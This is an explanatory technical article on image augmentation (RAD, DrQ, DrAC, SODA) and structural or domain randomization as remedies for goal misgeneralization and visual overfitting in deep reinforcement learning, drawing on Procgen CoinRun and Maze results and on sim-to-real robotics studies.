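# Image augmentation and structural randomization as remedies for wrong goals in reinforcement learning

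## What can be varied when a reinforcement learning agent is trained

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, such as a video game, a simulated kitchen or a real robot's workbench. After each action the environment returns an observation, often an image, and a number called the reward. The training algorithm adjusts the agent so that it collects more reward over time. An agent can reach near-perfect scores and still do badly in a setting only slightly different from the one it trained in. Sometimes it stops acting competently because the images look different. In other cases it stays skilful but pursues the wrong thing, because that thing always appeared with the reward in training.

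One common remedy, observation augmentation, changes the image the agent receives but not the underlying state, the correct action or the reward. Another, structural randomization, changes the task itself from one episode to the next, for example by varying where objects are, the layout of a maze, how slippery the floor is or which things give reward.

The rule by which an agent picks its actions is its policy. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, states the aim of training as finding the policy π that maximizes the expected sum of rewards from a starting state s₀:

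V_π(s₀) = E[ Σₜ R(sₜ, aₜ) | s₀ ]

Here R is the reward function and aₜ is the action at time t. The value function V gives the reward the agent can expect to collect from a given state onward if it keeps to its policy. Many algorithms learn a policy and a value function side by side. *Learning to Play* (2026) gives their usual names, the actor for the policy and the critic for the value function. The actor uses the critic's estimates to judge which actions turned out better than expected, which is less noisy than using raw rewards. The two parts can go wrong separately. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) reports a game-playing agent whose actor and critic had learned different wrong goals.

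### What a level can change

Murphy's formula describes a single environment. To ask whether an agent copes with new settings, one needs a whole collection of them and a way to say how they differ. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use the contextual Markov decision process, a tuple

M = (S′, A, O, R, T, C, φ, p(s′|c), p(c)).

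S′ is the set of underlying states, A the set of actions, O the set of possible observations and C the set of contexts. A context c is like a level in a video game. It is one concrete instance of the environment and stays the same for a whole episode. The distribution p(c) gives how often each level comes up, and training and testing use different sets of levels. Kirk and colleagues hold the set of actions constant, but the rest of the tuple depends on c, so four things can change from level to level.

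| What changes | Symbol | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Observation function | φ, from state and level to image | new background, shifted colours |
| Starting state | p(s′ given c) | an object in a new place, a new maze layout |
| Dynamics | T, from state and action to next state | less friction, a heavier object |
| Reward function | R, from state and level to a number | gems pay instead of coins |

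The usual image augmentations all belong in the first row. A crop cuts away part of the frame, colour jitter shifts hue and brightness, and a random convolution passes the image through a small filter layer with random weights, which scrambles colours and textures. The agent receives ψ(φ(s′, c)) instead of φ(s′, c), where ψ is a randomly chosen transformation, and the rest of the tuple is unchanged. A level lasts for an episode, but an augmentation can change from frame to frame, so it is not always a "context" in the strict sense.

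Changing the friction coefficient alters T and is just as easy to classify. Moving a coin is harder to classify because it changes the state but also relocates the reward. Let x be the position of the player's character and k the position of the coin, and let the reward be 10 when x = k and 0 otherwise. If the designer moves the coin, the starting state has a different k. The formula for the reward stays the same, but the reward is now at another spot on the map. This differs from rewriting R so that, say, gems give a reward and coins do not. Kirk and colleagues point out that when R is rewritten, the policy often needs some indication of the current goal, since otherwise no single policy can solve every level.

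Of the 55 environments in the survey, 42 vary the state, 29 the observation, 20 the reward and 19 the dynamics. Designers have mostly varied what is easier to change, since redrawing the graphics or rearranging objects takes less work than building a simulator with adjustable physics.

Two narrower frameworks split this scheme almost exactly along the line between the two remedies. Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, fix the states, dynamics and reward once and for all and let the level θ change only the observation:

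φ_θ(s) = h(f(s), g_θ(s))

The function f renders the things that matter and look the same in every level, such as the character and the monsters, g_θ renders the decoration specific to level θ, and h combines them into one image. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) does nearly the reverse. In its framework, a level sets the starting state and the dynamics, one reward function applies throughout, and the policy has direct access to the state and the level, so images play no part in the main analysis. Each framework suits its purpose, but a result about overfitting to backgrounds in the first does not carry over to a result about wrong goals in the second, because each holds constant what the other varies.

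### The trouble with "domain randomization"

Domain randomization, the most common name for random variation in training, covers both kinds of change. Taken broadly, it means training on levels drawn at random from a fixed distribution over environment settings. Kirk and colleagues define it about that broadly and remark that procedural level generation can count as a form of it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use the term for sampling whole maze levels, including the position of the cheese.

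Roboticists tend to use "randomization" for changes to both appearance and physics. *SimVLA* (2026), which trains a mobile robot in simulated kitchens, randomizes the camera's position, the colour of objects and the lighting, as well as the height of the cabinets and the mass of objects (between 0.1 and 0.5 kg). *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the term to dynamics, actuation, starting states and appearance, with 920 lighting conditions and 957 textures, and adds colour jitter, blur and greyscale. According to its appendix, these randomizations significantly improved transfer from simulation to the real robot, but this result doesn't show whether the textures or the physics caused the improvement.

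The reverse confusion also occurs. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) covered random rectangles of each frame with random colours. This is only observation augmentation, but they noted that it closely resembles the domain randomization in a 2017 robotics paper by Tobin and colleagues. Kirk and colleagues list that paper under variation in dynamics in their table of methods.

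*Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data* (2026) reports a division of domain randomization into visual randomization (lighting, textures, backgrounds) and dynamics randomization (mass, friction, contact forces). *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* (2025) separates observation-based from transition-based methods. Both divisions help, but neither has an obvious place for moving an object across the room, which changes no texture and no law of motion. Moving objects is the change that matters most for wrong goals. A claim that domain randomization does or does not cure wrong goals is too vague to test unless it specifies which settings were varied.

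### CoinRun and Maze

Much of the evidence on wrong goals comes from two games in Procgen, a suite of 16 arcade-style games built to test generalization (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019, *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*). In every game, the agent sees a 64-by-64-pixel colour image and chooses among 15 actions. A random seed determines the level, and researchers typically train the agent on a few hundred seeds and then test it on the full range.

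In CoinRun, the character starts at the far left of the level and a single coin lies at the far right, with saws, pacing enemies and chasms in between. The character dies if it touches an obstacle or falls into a chasm, and only the coin gives a reward. In the original version, the episode ends when the character takes the coin, dies or uses up 1,000 time steps. The level generator varies the number and type of platform sections, the position of crates, and the kind and position of obstacles, but it always puts the coin at the far right. It also varies how the level looks. *Network Randomization* (2019) lists 34 themes for backgrounds, 6 for the ground, 5 for the character and 9 for obstacles, which would make 9,180 looks if they combine freely.

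In Maze, the player is a mouse that must find the only piece of cheese. The generator builds each maze with Kruskal's algorithm, a standard method for joining points into a tree, at sizes from 3 by 3 to 25 by 25 cells, and again varies the graphics. *Offline RL Policies Should be Trained to be Adaptive* (2022) states that the image shows the entire maze, including the cheese, and that the mouse has 500 steps. A variant that tests memory shows only a small patch around the mouse.

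In the original Maze, the cheese is placed at random, so Langosco and colleagues had to fix it in the upper right corner to make "go to the corner" and "go to the cheese" produce the same behavior. CoinRun needed no such change, because under its standard rules an agent that goes right also gets the coin. Kirk and colleagues correctly classify the Procgen suite as varying both observation and state, but this could mislead, because a game can vary its state in many ways without varying the feature that would distinguish two goals.

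### Fumbling and running past the coin

An agent can rely on the wrong feature of its training levels in two different senses. One is a visual shortcut, an appearance cue that predicts the right action in training but not elsewhere. Song and colleagues found a clear case in the video game *Sonic the Hedgehog*, where they trained agents on 47 levels, with reward for moving forward, and tested them on 11 others. Saliency maps, which show the pixels that most influence the agent's output, highlighted the timer and scoreboard in the corner of the screen. The game is deterministic, so on a familiar level the timer is a fairly good guide to when to jump. An agent that received only the scoreboard still reached the training target of 5,000 points of reward. When the researchers blacked out the scoreboard during training, mean test reward rose from 1,052 to 1,141 with one network and from 1,130 to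 1,250 with another, against a standard deviation of 40 between runs. These gains are modest, and the maps also highlighted clouds and background textures, so the scoreboard was probably not the only shortcut.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues define a proxy goal as a reward function whose optimal behaviour is similar to that of the intended goal in most training situations but radically different in some new ones. In CoinRun, the intended goal rewards the agent for reaching the coin, and the proxy goal rewards it for reaching the right-hand end of the level. In every standard level, the coin is at that end. Abdel Sadek and colleagues relate proxy goals to the older idea of shortcut learning, with the difference that the shortcut is in the reward function the agent appears to follow and not merely in its policy.

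The two kinds of mistake tend to produce different failures, which Langosco and colleagues illustrate with CoinRun in slides for their 2022 conference talk. If the contrast of the image changes, the result is a capability failure, in which the agent's skills no longer transfer and it fumbles even though the level is no harder than before. If only the coin's position changes, the agent clears the obstacles as well as ever but runs past the coin to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralization, in which the agent stays competent in the new setting but pursues a proxy goal. They consider it potentially the more dangerous failure because a competent agent can use its skills to reach arbitrarily bad states, while an incompetent one causes only accidents.

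Langosco and colleagues try to define precisely what it means for an agent to be competent but pursue something other than the intended goal. They compare two probabilities for a trajectory τ, the record of what the agent did in one episode. The first, p_agt(τ), is the probability of τ if it came from an agent optimizing some reward function, averaged over a range of candidate reward functions. The second, p_dev(τ), is the probability of τ under a mixture of policies that optimize nothing in particular. A policy misgeneralizes its goal if its test reward is low and p_agt(τ) exceeds p_dev(τ) on average.

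They tried the test in a small grid world. For trajectories that went competently to the old goal location, the probability of goal-directedness was 0.9999, the same as for a policy that always found the real goal. For a policy that had memorized one route and got stuck when its starting point moved, it was 0.0674. The definition therefore separates these cases, but for now it can be computed only in toy environments. They concede that in larger ones a sensible range of candidate rewards is hard to specify and the sums become intractable. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) adds that they never formally define what counts as low reward. For CoinRun, the diagnosis rests on watching where the agent goes, which seems good enough when an agent runs past a coin but less so when its behaviour is harder to interpret.

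Most benchmark papers report only a test score, not why the agent failed. An agent that plays badly because the background is new and an agent that runs past a moved coin both lose reward, so the average score does not show which kind of failure a remedy has reduced.

### Where researchers had tested augmentation

Kirk and colleagues sorted methods for improving generalization by the kind of variation on which their inventors had evaluated them. The row for data augmentation has ten entries under observation, two under state, and none under dynamics or reward. Both state entries also appear under observation. The row for domain randomization has five entries under dynamics, one under state, and none under observation, plus procedural generation as a method for every kind of variation. The two state entries for augmentation are UCB-DrAC, which picks among augmentations automatically during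 training, and PAADA, which generates them adversarially. Both are probably listed under state because they were evaluated on Procgen, where appearance and layout change together, so even these two don't test augmentation against structural change alone.

The survey first appeared in 2021, and its table covers the field up to about that date. The survey attributes the table's lopsidedness to practicality, since useful augmentations are easiest to write for visual variation. An empty cell therefore means only that the surveyed papers did not include the experiment, not that augmentation fails there.

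## The case for augmenting the image

Supporters of observation augmentation argue that much of what goes wrong in a new setting comes from misreading the image, because large networks readily pick up visual shortcuts such as the colour of the sky. *Network Randomization* isolates this effect in CoinRun. After 100 million training steps on one level, an agent collected the coin every time. When the background changed but the platforms, the two moving obstacles and the coin stayed the same, it succeeded in only 34.6% of attempts.

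Outside games, appearance changes constantly, so the lighting and clutter a robot encounters may differ from those it trained with. In *Augmentron* (2026), robots trained on real recordings succeeded in 66.7% of trials in familiar scenes, but in 18.0% of trials with unfamiliar distractors in view. Replacing half of the recordings with visually augmented data raised the success rate with distractors to 45.3%.

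Augmentation is also cheap. Only someone with access to a simulator can redraw its scenes or move its objects, whereas a crop or a filter works on pixels the agent has already received, including those from a real camera. It can even supply more visual variety than a simulator does. *Network Randomization* compares the two in DeepMind Lab, a 3D maze game, and in a simulated block-lifting task, with test scenes in unseen styles:

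| Training | Maze score | Block-lifting score |
|---|---|---|
| One visual style | 55.4 | 59.2 |
| Many styles from the renderer (16 for the maze, 25 for the blocks) | 218.3 | 168.8 |
| One visual style plus random filters | 358.2 | 356.8 |

These are means of three runs, and the mean of 168.8 has a standard deviation of 155.8. Sixteen or 25 fixed styles also provide much less variety than a filter that changes at every training iteration. The comparison shows that filters are an easy way to add variety, but it doesn't show that they would beat a renderer with thousands of styles.

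### What each transformation removes

An augmentation makes some cue unreliable, so the agent does better by relying on something else. The transformation determines which cue becomes unreliable.

| Transformation | What happens to the frame | Cue that becomes unreliable |
|---|---|---|
| Crop or shift | A random window of the frame replaces the whole, so everything moves by a few pixels | Exact position on the screen |
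| Cutout | Boxes, black or in random colours, cover parts of the frame | Any single patch |
| Colour jitter | Hue, saturation and brightness vary at random | Exact colours |
| Random convolution | A small filter with random weights recomputes each pixel from its neighbours | Colours and fine textures |
| Overlay | An unrelated photograph blends with the frame | A clean or familiar background |

Cropping an image both hides the edges of the frame and shifts the rest. In *Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Data*, Laskin, Lee and colleagues (2020) tested the two effects separately and found that shifting the image produced the benefit, while hiding the edges did little. They also mapped where the network's activity was concentrated when it controlled a simulated walking figure. The activity was concentrated at the forward knee without augmentation but spread along the edges of the whole body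 with crops.

A random convolution changes colours consistently, so two objects of the same colour still match afterwards. *Network Randomization* points out that an agent could therefore still learn which key opens which door. The overlay blends each frame o with a photograph ε using the formula (1 − α)o + αε. Hansen and Wang (2020) introduced it in *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning by Soft Data Augmentation*, where they set α to 0.5 and drew the photographs from a collection of 1.8 million scenes.

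An image-classification test in *Network Randomization* shows how much the choice of augmentation matters. The training set contained bright dogs and dark cats, and the test set contained dark dogs and bright cats. An ordinary classifier got 40.3% of the test images right, which is worse than guessing. Cutout reached only 41.2%, since covering part of a dark animal leaves the rest dark. Colour jitter reached only 43.5%, probably because its brightness changes were too mild to turn a dark animal into a bright one. Random convolutions reached 84.4%. Converting the images to grey reached 70.9% even though it preserves differences in brightness, so the classifier may have relied on hue as well.

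An augmentation is only valid if it leaves the right answer alone. Kostrikov, Yarats and Fergus (2020), in *Image Augmentation Is All You Need*, state the condition with the Q-function, Q(s, a), which gives the return an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s. A transformation f with random parameters ν is "optimality invariant" if

Q(s, a) = Q(f(s, ν), a) for every state, action and ν.

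Shifting the image by four pixels normally meets this condition, but flipping it left to right generally does not, because the flip mirrors the picture without swapping the left and right actions. The algorithms below don't check the condition, so the designer has to know the task well enough to choose augmentations that meet it.

### Training on altered frames

The simplest method is RAD, from Laskin and colleagues. The agent plays with ordinary images and stores its experience. For each update, the algorithm draws a batch of that experience, alters each item at random and trains on the result with no other change. Agents often receive several consecutive frames at once so that they can judge speed. RAD alters every frame in such a stack in the same way, so that a ball at rest doesn't appear to move.

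With Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a standard algorithm that learns from a store of past experience, the effect was dramatic. Laskin and colleagues used the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated movement tasks with a maximum score of about 1,000. After 500,000 steps on the walking task, SAC scored 42 from images and 918 with RAD. The agent trained and was tested in the same environment, though, so this is a result about learning speed. For generalization they turned to three Procgen games, with three runs each:

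- In BigFish, crops raised the test score from 4.3 to 6.7 with 200 training levels. With only 100 levels the score was 5.4, still above that of the ordinary agent with 200.
- In StarPilot, the best augmentations raised the score from 20.3 to 24.5.
- In Jumper, no augmentation helped with 200 levels. Laskin and colleagues attribute this to the game's new map layouts, which call for "structural generalization".

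DrQ, the method of Kostrikov and colleagues, puts the altered images to further use. It pads each 84-by-84-pixel image by four pixels on every side and cuts out a random 84-by-84 window. It then averages the critic's estimates over several such shifts. A critic learns by moving its estimate for the current state toward a target, which combines the reward r just received with the estimated value of the next state s′. In DrQ the target is

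y = r + γ · (1/K) Σₖ Q(f(s′, νₖ), aₖ),

where γ discounts later rewards, K is the number of shifted copies and the policy picks each aₖ after receiving its own copy. Suppose r = 1, γ = 0.99 and two copies of the next frame get the estimates 9 and 11. Either copy alone would give a target of 9.91 or 11.89, while the average gives 10.9. The current frame can also appear in M shifted versions, all trained toward that target. With K = M = 1, DrQ reduces to RAD, apart from details such as the choice of augmentation.

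Kostrikov and colleagues found a direct sign that appearance was the problem. Without augmentation, larger image encoders (the range was 220,000 to 2.4 million parameters) performed worse, which usually indicates overfitting, but with random shifts all sizes performed about equally well. These experiments also did not test on unseen scenes.

Network randomization aims at unseen scenes from the start. At every training iteration, the method draws new weights for a single convolutional layer between the image and the network. One time in ten it lets the image through unchanged, because training only on scrambled images can make learning harder. The agent also plays on the filtered image, not just the stored copy. An extra term in the loss,

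β · ‖h(f(s)) − h(s)‖²,

pulls together the network's internal features h for the filtered and the clean frame. At test time the agent passes each frame through ten random filters and averages the ten sets of action probabilities.

On the single-level CoinRun test described above, this method raised success with unseen backgrounds from 34.6% to 78.1%. Cutout reached 41.9% and colour jitter 43.1%. Dropout, a standard remedy for overfitting that switches off random parts of the network, reached only 25.3%, which was worse than using no remedy. In a larger test, agents trained on 500 levels with half of the game's visual themes and were tested on 1,000 new levels with the other half. Success was 58.7% with this method and 39.8% with cutout. Each figure is a mean of three runs.

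### Why PPO needs the original frame

Most work on Procgen uses proximal policy optimization (PPO), an actor-critic algorithm that makes several updates from each batch of experience. The policy changes a little with every update, so PPO weights each stored action by the ratio

ρ = π_new(a|s) / π_old(a|s),

the action's probability now divided by its probability when the agent took it. PPO multiplies ρ by the advantage A, a measure of how much better than expected the action turned out. To stop the policy from moving too far at once, it gives no credit for pushing ρ outside a narrow range, typically 0.8 to 1.2.

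RAD puts the altered frame into this formula. Raileanu, Goldstein and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Data Augmentation for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the ratio then no longer means what PPO needs it to mean. Suppose an agent in front of a chasm jumps with probability 0.5 and the jump goes well, so that A = +1. Before the first update, the new and old policies are identical and ρ = 0.5/0.5 = 1. Now let the numerator use a recoloured copy of the frame:

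- If the network gives jumping a probability of 0.1 on the copy, ρ = 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. The successful jump gets a fifth of its proper weight.
- If it gives jumping a probability of 0.9, ρ = 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. This is above the limit of 1.2, so the jump has no effect on the update at all.

The policy has not changed in either case. The ratio differs from 1 only because the two images differ, but PPO treats this as a change in behaviour. Using the altered frame in the denominator as well would bring ρ back to 1 but cause another error. Half the actions in the batch would be jumps, because the agent chose them from the original frame, but the policy would jump only a tenth of the time on the altered frame. Network randomization seems to avoid both problems, because its agent already chooses actions from the filtered frame.

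DrAC, the remedy that Raileanu and colleagues propose, keeps the original frame in the PPO objective and uses the altered one only in two penalties:

G_π = KL[π(a|s) | π(a|f(s))]

G_V = (V(s) − V(f(s)))²

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far apart two probability distributions are and is zero when they are equal. The combined objective, which training maximizes, is

J_DrAC = J_PPO − α_r (G_π + G_V),

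with α_r = 0.1 in the experiments. Take the agent at the chasm again, with probabilities of 0.5 for jumping and 0.5 for running on the original frame, and 0.1 and 0.9 on the copy. Then G_π = 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.1) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.9) ≈ 0.51. If the critic's estimates are 8 and 6, G_V = 4, and the total deduction is 0.1 × 4.51 ≈ 0.45. Only the outputs for the altered frame receive the correction, so the response to the original serves as the model to copy. Neither penalty contains the reward. They spread whatever the agent currently does on the original frame to its altered versions, whether or not it is the right thing to do.

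*A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls RAD's approach implicit regularization and DrAC's explicit regularization. The difference mattered when Raileanu and colleagues used greyscale and random convolutions in the games Chaser, Miner and StarPilot. RAD performed well below plain PPO, while DrAC with the same transformations matched or beat PPO.

### The Procgen scores

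No single augmentation was best everywhere. Crops won in about half of the 16 Procgen games, colour jitter in three and random convolutions in CoinRun and Jumper. Raileanu and colleagues therefore let the algorithm choose. Before each update, UCB-DrAC picks the transformation f with the highest value of

Q(f) + c · √(ln t / N(f)),

where Q(f) is the average return after the last ten updates with f, t counts all updates so far and N(f) counts those that used f. The square root favours transformations the algorithm has seldom tried.

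The agents trained on 200 levels of each game for 25 million steps and then played levels from the full range, with ten random seeds per method. The scores below are percentages of PPO's score on the same game, aggregated over all 16 games.

| Method | What it alters | Training mean | Test mean | Test median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Nothing | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Network randomization | Image | 87.6 | 78.0 | 91.6 |
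| Prioritized level replay | Order of levels | 106.7 | 128.3 | 107.1 |
| RAD, best augmentation | Image | 109.1 | 131.3 | 114.2 |
| DrAC, best augmentation | Image | 119.6 | 138.1 | 118.5 |
| UCB-DrAC | Image | 118.9 | 139.7 | 118.5 |

UCB-DrAC's 139.7% was the headline result, and it is a fairer measure than the scores in the two rows above it. Raileanu and colleagues picked the "best" augmentation for RAD and DrAC using test levels, which inflates both scores, whereas UCB-DrAC selects its augmentation during training.

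The improvement varies widely between games. UCB-DrAC's test score was 9.7 in BigFish, compared with 4.0 for PPO, and 8.9 in Plunder, compared with 5.0, but in CoinRun both methods scored 8.5. The paper lists PPO's Dodgeball score as 11.7, which must be a misprint for 1.7, since only the smaller number gives an average near the reported one. With that correction, four games (BigFish, Dodgeball, Plunder and Heist) account for most of the gain, and the average improvement in the other twelve is about 12%.

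Prioritized level replay reached 128.3% by changing how often the agent revisits each training level, without altering any image. An improvement of this size on Procgen is therefore weak evidence that appearance was the problem. Layouts change along with graphics, so a method can gain by helping with either. Raileanu and colleagues also report that level replay and UCB-DrAC together beat PPO by 76%, so the two methods probably help in partly different ways.

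One test isolated appearance by replacing the background of training frames and measuring how much the agent's action probabilities shifted. The average divergence was 0.25 for PPO, 0.19 for RAD and 0.16 for UCB-DrAC. A second test checked whether the network's features could be used to match moments in one playthrough to moments in another with a different background, and back again. This worked for 20.5% of frames with PPO and 27.7% with UCB-DrAC. Augmentation made the agents less sensitive to the background, but they were still some way from invariant.

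### Learning from clean frames

Strong transformations such as random convolutions can upset training even when they remove the right cue. Hansen and Wang responded with SODA, short for soft data augmentation, which reserves the strong transformations for a separate task. The part of the network that chooses actions trains only on frames without them, although these still get a random crop. The separate task trains the encoder, which turns images into features, in four steps:

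1. Alter a frame with a random convolution or an overlay.
2. Encode the altered frame and use its features to predict those of the clean frame.
3. Take the clean features from a second encoder, whose weights are a slow-moving average of the first.
4. Adjust the first encoder to shrink the squared difference between prediction and target.

Training alternates between this task and ordinary reinforcement learning, which share the encoder.

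To test it, Hansen and Wang built the DMControl Generalization Benchmark. Agents train on a movement task in one fixed scene. At test time the scene has random colours or a video playing in the background, while the body, its physics and the reward stay the same. This is a much cleaner test of visual generalization than Procgen. Averaged over five tasks with video backgrounds, with five runs each, the reported scores come to:

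| Strong augmentation | Fed directly to the learner | SODA |
|---|---|---|
| None (crop only) | 521 | – |
| Random convolution | 277 | 583 |
| Overlay | 743 | 810 |

Most of SODA's lead over the crop-only agent comes from the overlay. Separating the two tasks adds a modest 67 points with the overlay, but an agent trained with random convolutions is usable only when the tasks are separated. Hansen and Wang suspect that random convolutions generalize less well to videos because they vary fewer aspects of the image.

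### Where results stood in 2026

All of these methods date from 2019 or 2020, and their scores are no longer the best available, but later work still uses the techniques behind them. *Mastering Visual Continuous Control* (2021) lists six recent algorithms built around such augmentations and introduces DrQ-v2, which became a common baseline. *Now You See That* (2026), on humanoid robots that walk by camera, describes augmentation as a fundamental technique. For depth cameras, it recommends imitating the sensor's faults, such as optical distortion and noise that depends on distance. *Task-Relevant Representation Decoupling for Visual Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (2026) combines several augmentations to get more variety than any single one offers.

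*VIGOR* (Park, Myung and colleagues, 2026) applied the approach to agents that plan with a learned model of the results of their actions. These agents are especially vulnerable to strange backgrounds. If a background distorts the features of the current frame, the model's predictions are wrong from the start, and the error grows with each predicted step. VIGOR gives half of each batch a random shift and the other half a shift plus an overlay. It then trains the model so that its predictions from either half match the features of lightly shifted later frames, and adds a loss adapted from SODA to stabilize the encoder. Applying the overlay to the whole batch instead gave only 48% of VIGOR's score.

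The evaluation covers seven kinds of visual change, while most earlier work used two. On six DeepMind Control tasks, VIGOR averaged 777.6, against 752.0 for the next-best method and 626.1 for DrQ-v2, which uses only random shifts. On four simulated robot-arm tasks, VIGOR averaged 131.8, against 91.8 for the next-best method and 41.0 for DrQ-v2. But without the top and bottom quarters of the results, VIGOR's robot-arm average falls to 58.7, so a minority of conditions accounts for much of its lead. Visual generalization has improved steadily in simple movement tasks but remains patchy in manipulation.

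Procgen is still used with much the same protocol. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) trains on 200 levels and tests on unseen ones, as Raileanu and colleagues did. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, shows why the older percentages need care. He found that an agent pressing buttons at random scores 3.15 in Heist. Raileanu and colleagues reported Heist scores of 2.4 for PPO and 4.0 for UCB-DrAC, so a gain of two thirds over PPO took the score from slightly below chance to slightly above it. This comparison is rough because the two papers used different evaluation code.

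Keshari also found that the same trained network's score can depend heavily on how it picks actions at test time. In the game Miner, sampling actions from the network's probabilities scored 5.93, while always taking the most probable action scored 0.60, below the 1.17 scored by random play. All eleven codebases in his audit that test on unseen levels, including those of RAD and UCB-DrAC, sample their PPO agents' actions. That keeps comparisons between them fair, but the scores only measure how well the agents play when their actions are sampled.

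### Better vision or better learning

The usual explanation for these gains is that augmentation teaches the network to ignore irrelevant features. Ma, Li and colleagues (2023) argue instead, in *Revisiting Plasticity in Visual Reinforcement Learning*, that augmentation mainly prevents the network from losing plasticity, its ability to keep learning from new data. Plasticity tends to decay in reinforcement learning because the data and the targets keep shifting as the agent improves.

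Their first experiment tested resets, which restore plasticity by giving parts of the network fresh random weights, with and without augmentation. Resets helped a great deal without augmentation but hardly at all with it, as expected if augmentation had already solved the same problem. Next they replaced the agent's encoder with one trained on ordinary photographs and froze it. Augmentation still improved learning by a wide margin, even though it could no longer improve the features. The weak part was the critic. Many of its units became inactive without augmentation, but with augmentation nearly as many stayed active as in a new network. Once the critic had recovered its plasticity early in training, they could switch augmentation off with little harm, but introducing augmentation too late could not undo the damage.

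*Revisiting Data Augmentation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives another reason augmentation could help learning itself. If the critic's estimates do not depend on the augmentation, the divergence between the policy's outputs for different augmented versions of an image sets an upper bound on the variance of the actor's loss. A penalty like DrAC's G_π reduces that divergence, which makes the updates less noisy.

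The plasticity account fits the early DeepMind Control results well, since RAD and DrQ trained and tested in the same scene and never had to handle a new appearance. It cannot explain the single-level CoinRun test, where the ordinary agent and the one with random filters both reached 100% on the training level, but with new backgrounds the ordinary agent scored 34.6% and the other 78.1%. SODA's training curves show that with random convolutions it learned about as fast as the ordinary agent, and it still generalized far better, so in both cases the benefit has to come from what the network learned to ignore.

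The Procgen results probably reflect both effects. UCB-DrAC raised the mean training score by 19% and the mean test score by 40%, which suggests that a good part of the gain came from better learning. The median gains, 2% on training levels and 19% on test levels, suggest that better learning contributed less. Neither comparison conclusively separates the two effects, since an agent that ignores backgrounds may also learn faster across 200 levels with different graphics.

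### Reward in the same place

All of these tests score the agent by its return, which depends on the same structure as in training. The DMControl benchmark changes only the look of the task. Procgen uses the same generator for the training and test levels, so a regularity of the generator that holds in the 200 training levels also holds in the test levels. Every CoinRun test above, including the 1,000 levels with unseen themes, keeps the coin at the far right, so the scores don't reveal whether the agent learned the intended goal or the proxy goal.

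An appendix to *Network Randomization* comes close to testing the difference. It describes a version of CoinRun with a fixed layout and two coins, one good and one bad, in different colours such as gold and silver. The agent did well even though random filters scrambled the colours that distinguish the coins, and it also beat the ordinary agent when the background changed. The appendix's explanation is that the agent could use other cues, such as the coin's location.

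## The case for varying positions, layouts and dynamics

Advocates of structural randomization argue that if two things always appear together in training, an agent gets the same reward whichever one it pursues. It can learn which one the reward depends on only if some training levels separate them.

In CoinRun, the coin always stands beside a tall wall at the end of the level. Suppose that the critic's estimate should rise by 2 points when this spot comes into view. For a simplified critic that adds w_coin when it detects a coin and w_wall when it detects a wall, training requires only that

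w_coin + w_wall = 2.

The pairs (2, 0), (1, 1), (0, 2) and (3, −1) all satisfy w_coin + w_wall = 2. A thousand more levels with new obstacles and backgrounds would give the same equation, but a single level with a coin in the middle and no wall nearby gives w_coin = 2, so w_wall must be 0.

The same ambiguity arises in real networks, although they don't add up two separate features. Without the extra level, the outcome depends on what the network learns most easily. Langosco and colleagues expect the network to favour proxies that rely on simpler features than the real goal does, or that give the agent something to pursue more often.

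### Randomized simulators

Roboticists took up structural randomization for a different reason, which was to make networks trained in simulation work on real robots. Training in simulation is cheap and safe, but simulated cameras and physics are never quite right, and a network that works in the simulator often fails on a real robot. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, made their simulator extremely varied instead of accurate, hoping that the real world would look like one more variation. They used supervised learning, with no agent or reward, to train a network to locate an object on a table from a single camera image. In each training image they randomized the textures, the lights, the camera and the positions of all objects, and added a random number of irrelevant objects, up to ten. On real photographs the detectors were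 off by about 1.5 cm on average, and a robot that relied on them picked up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts.

Accuracy fell markedly with fewer than 1,000 textures. With 1,000 textures, training on 1,000 images worked about as well as training on 10,000. Tobin and colleagues conclude that random textures matter more than random positions when data are scarce. But they never held the object's position constant, because the network had to predict it. If the object had always been in one spot, the network could have produced the right coordinates without using the image. Even with random positions, training sometimes got stuck on a network that placed every object at the centre of the table.

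Another of their tests is more relevant to wrong goals. They trained detectors without irrelevant objects on the table. On real images of a lone object, the average error was 1.5 cm, barely worse than the 1.3 cm of the full method. With other objects in view, it was 7.2 cm instead of 1.8 cm. One plausible explanation is that the detectors learned to locate whatever was on the table rather than, say, the cone, because their training images never distinguished the two. Clutter can also confuse a detector in other ways, but including extra objects in training did remove most of the error in cluttered scenes.

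Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017) applied the idea to physics in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*. They trained a simulated robot arm to push a puck to a target on a table while varying 95 parameters, including the mass of each link of the arm (from a quarter to four times its normal value), the puck's friction and the delay between actions. On the real arm, a policy without memory reached the target in 67% of trials if it had trained with random physics, and in none if it had not. A policy with memory reached it in 89%, presumably because it could infer from the first few movements how the puck slides, and in 91% when a packet of chips was attached to the bottom of the puck. The samples were small, between 10 and 28 trials, but luck is unlikely to explain the difference between 0% and 67%.

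Varying the physics accounted for only part of the benefit. When Peng and colleagues trained the policy with memory on a fixed delay between actions, its success rate on the real arm fell from 89% to 29%. When they instead left out the random noise they normally added to the sensor readings, it fell to 25%. That noise doesn't change the task, so it counts as observation augmentation.

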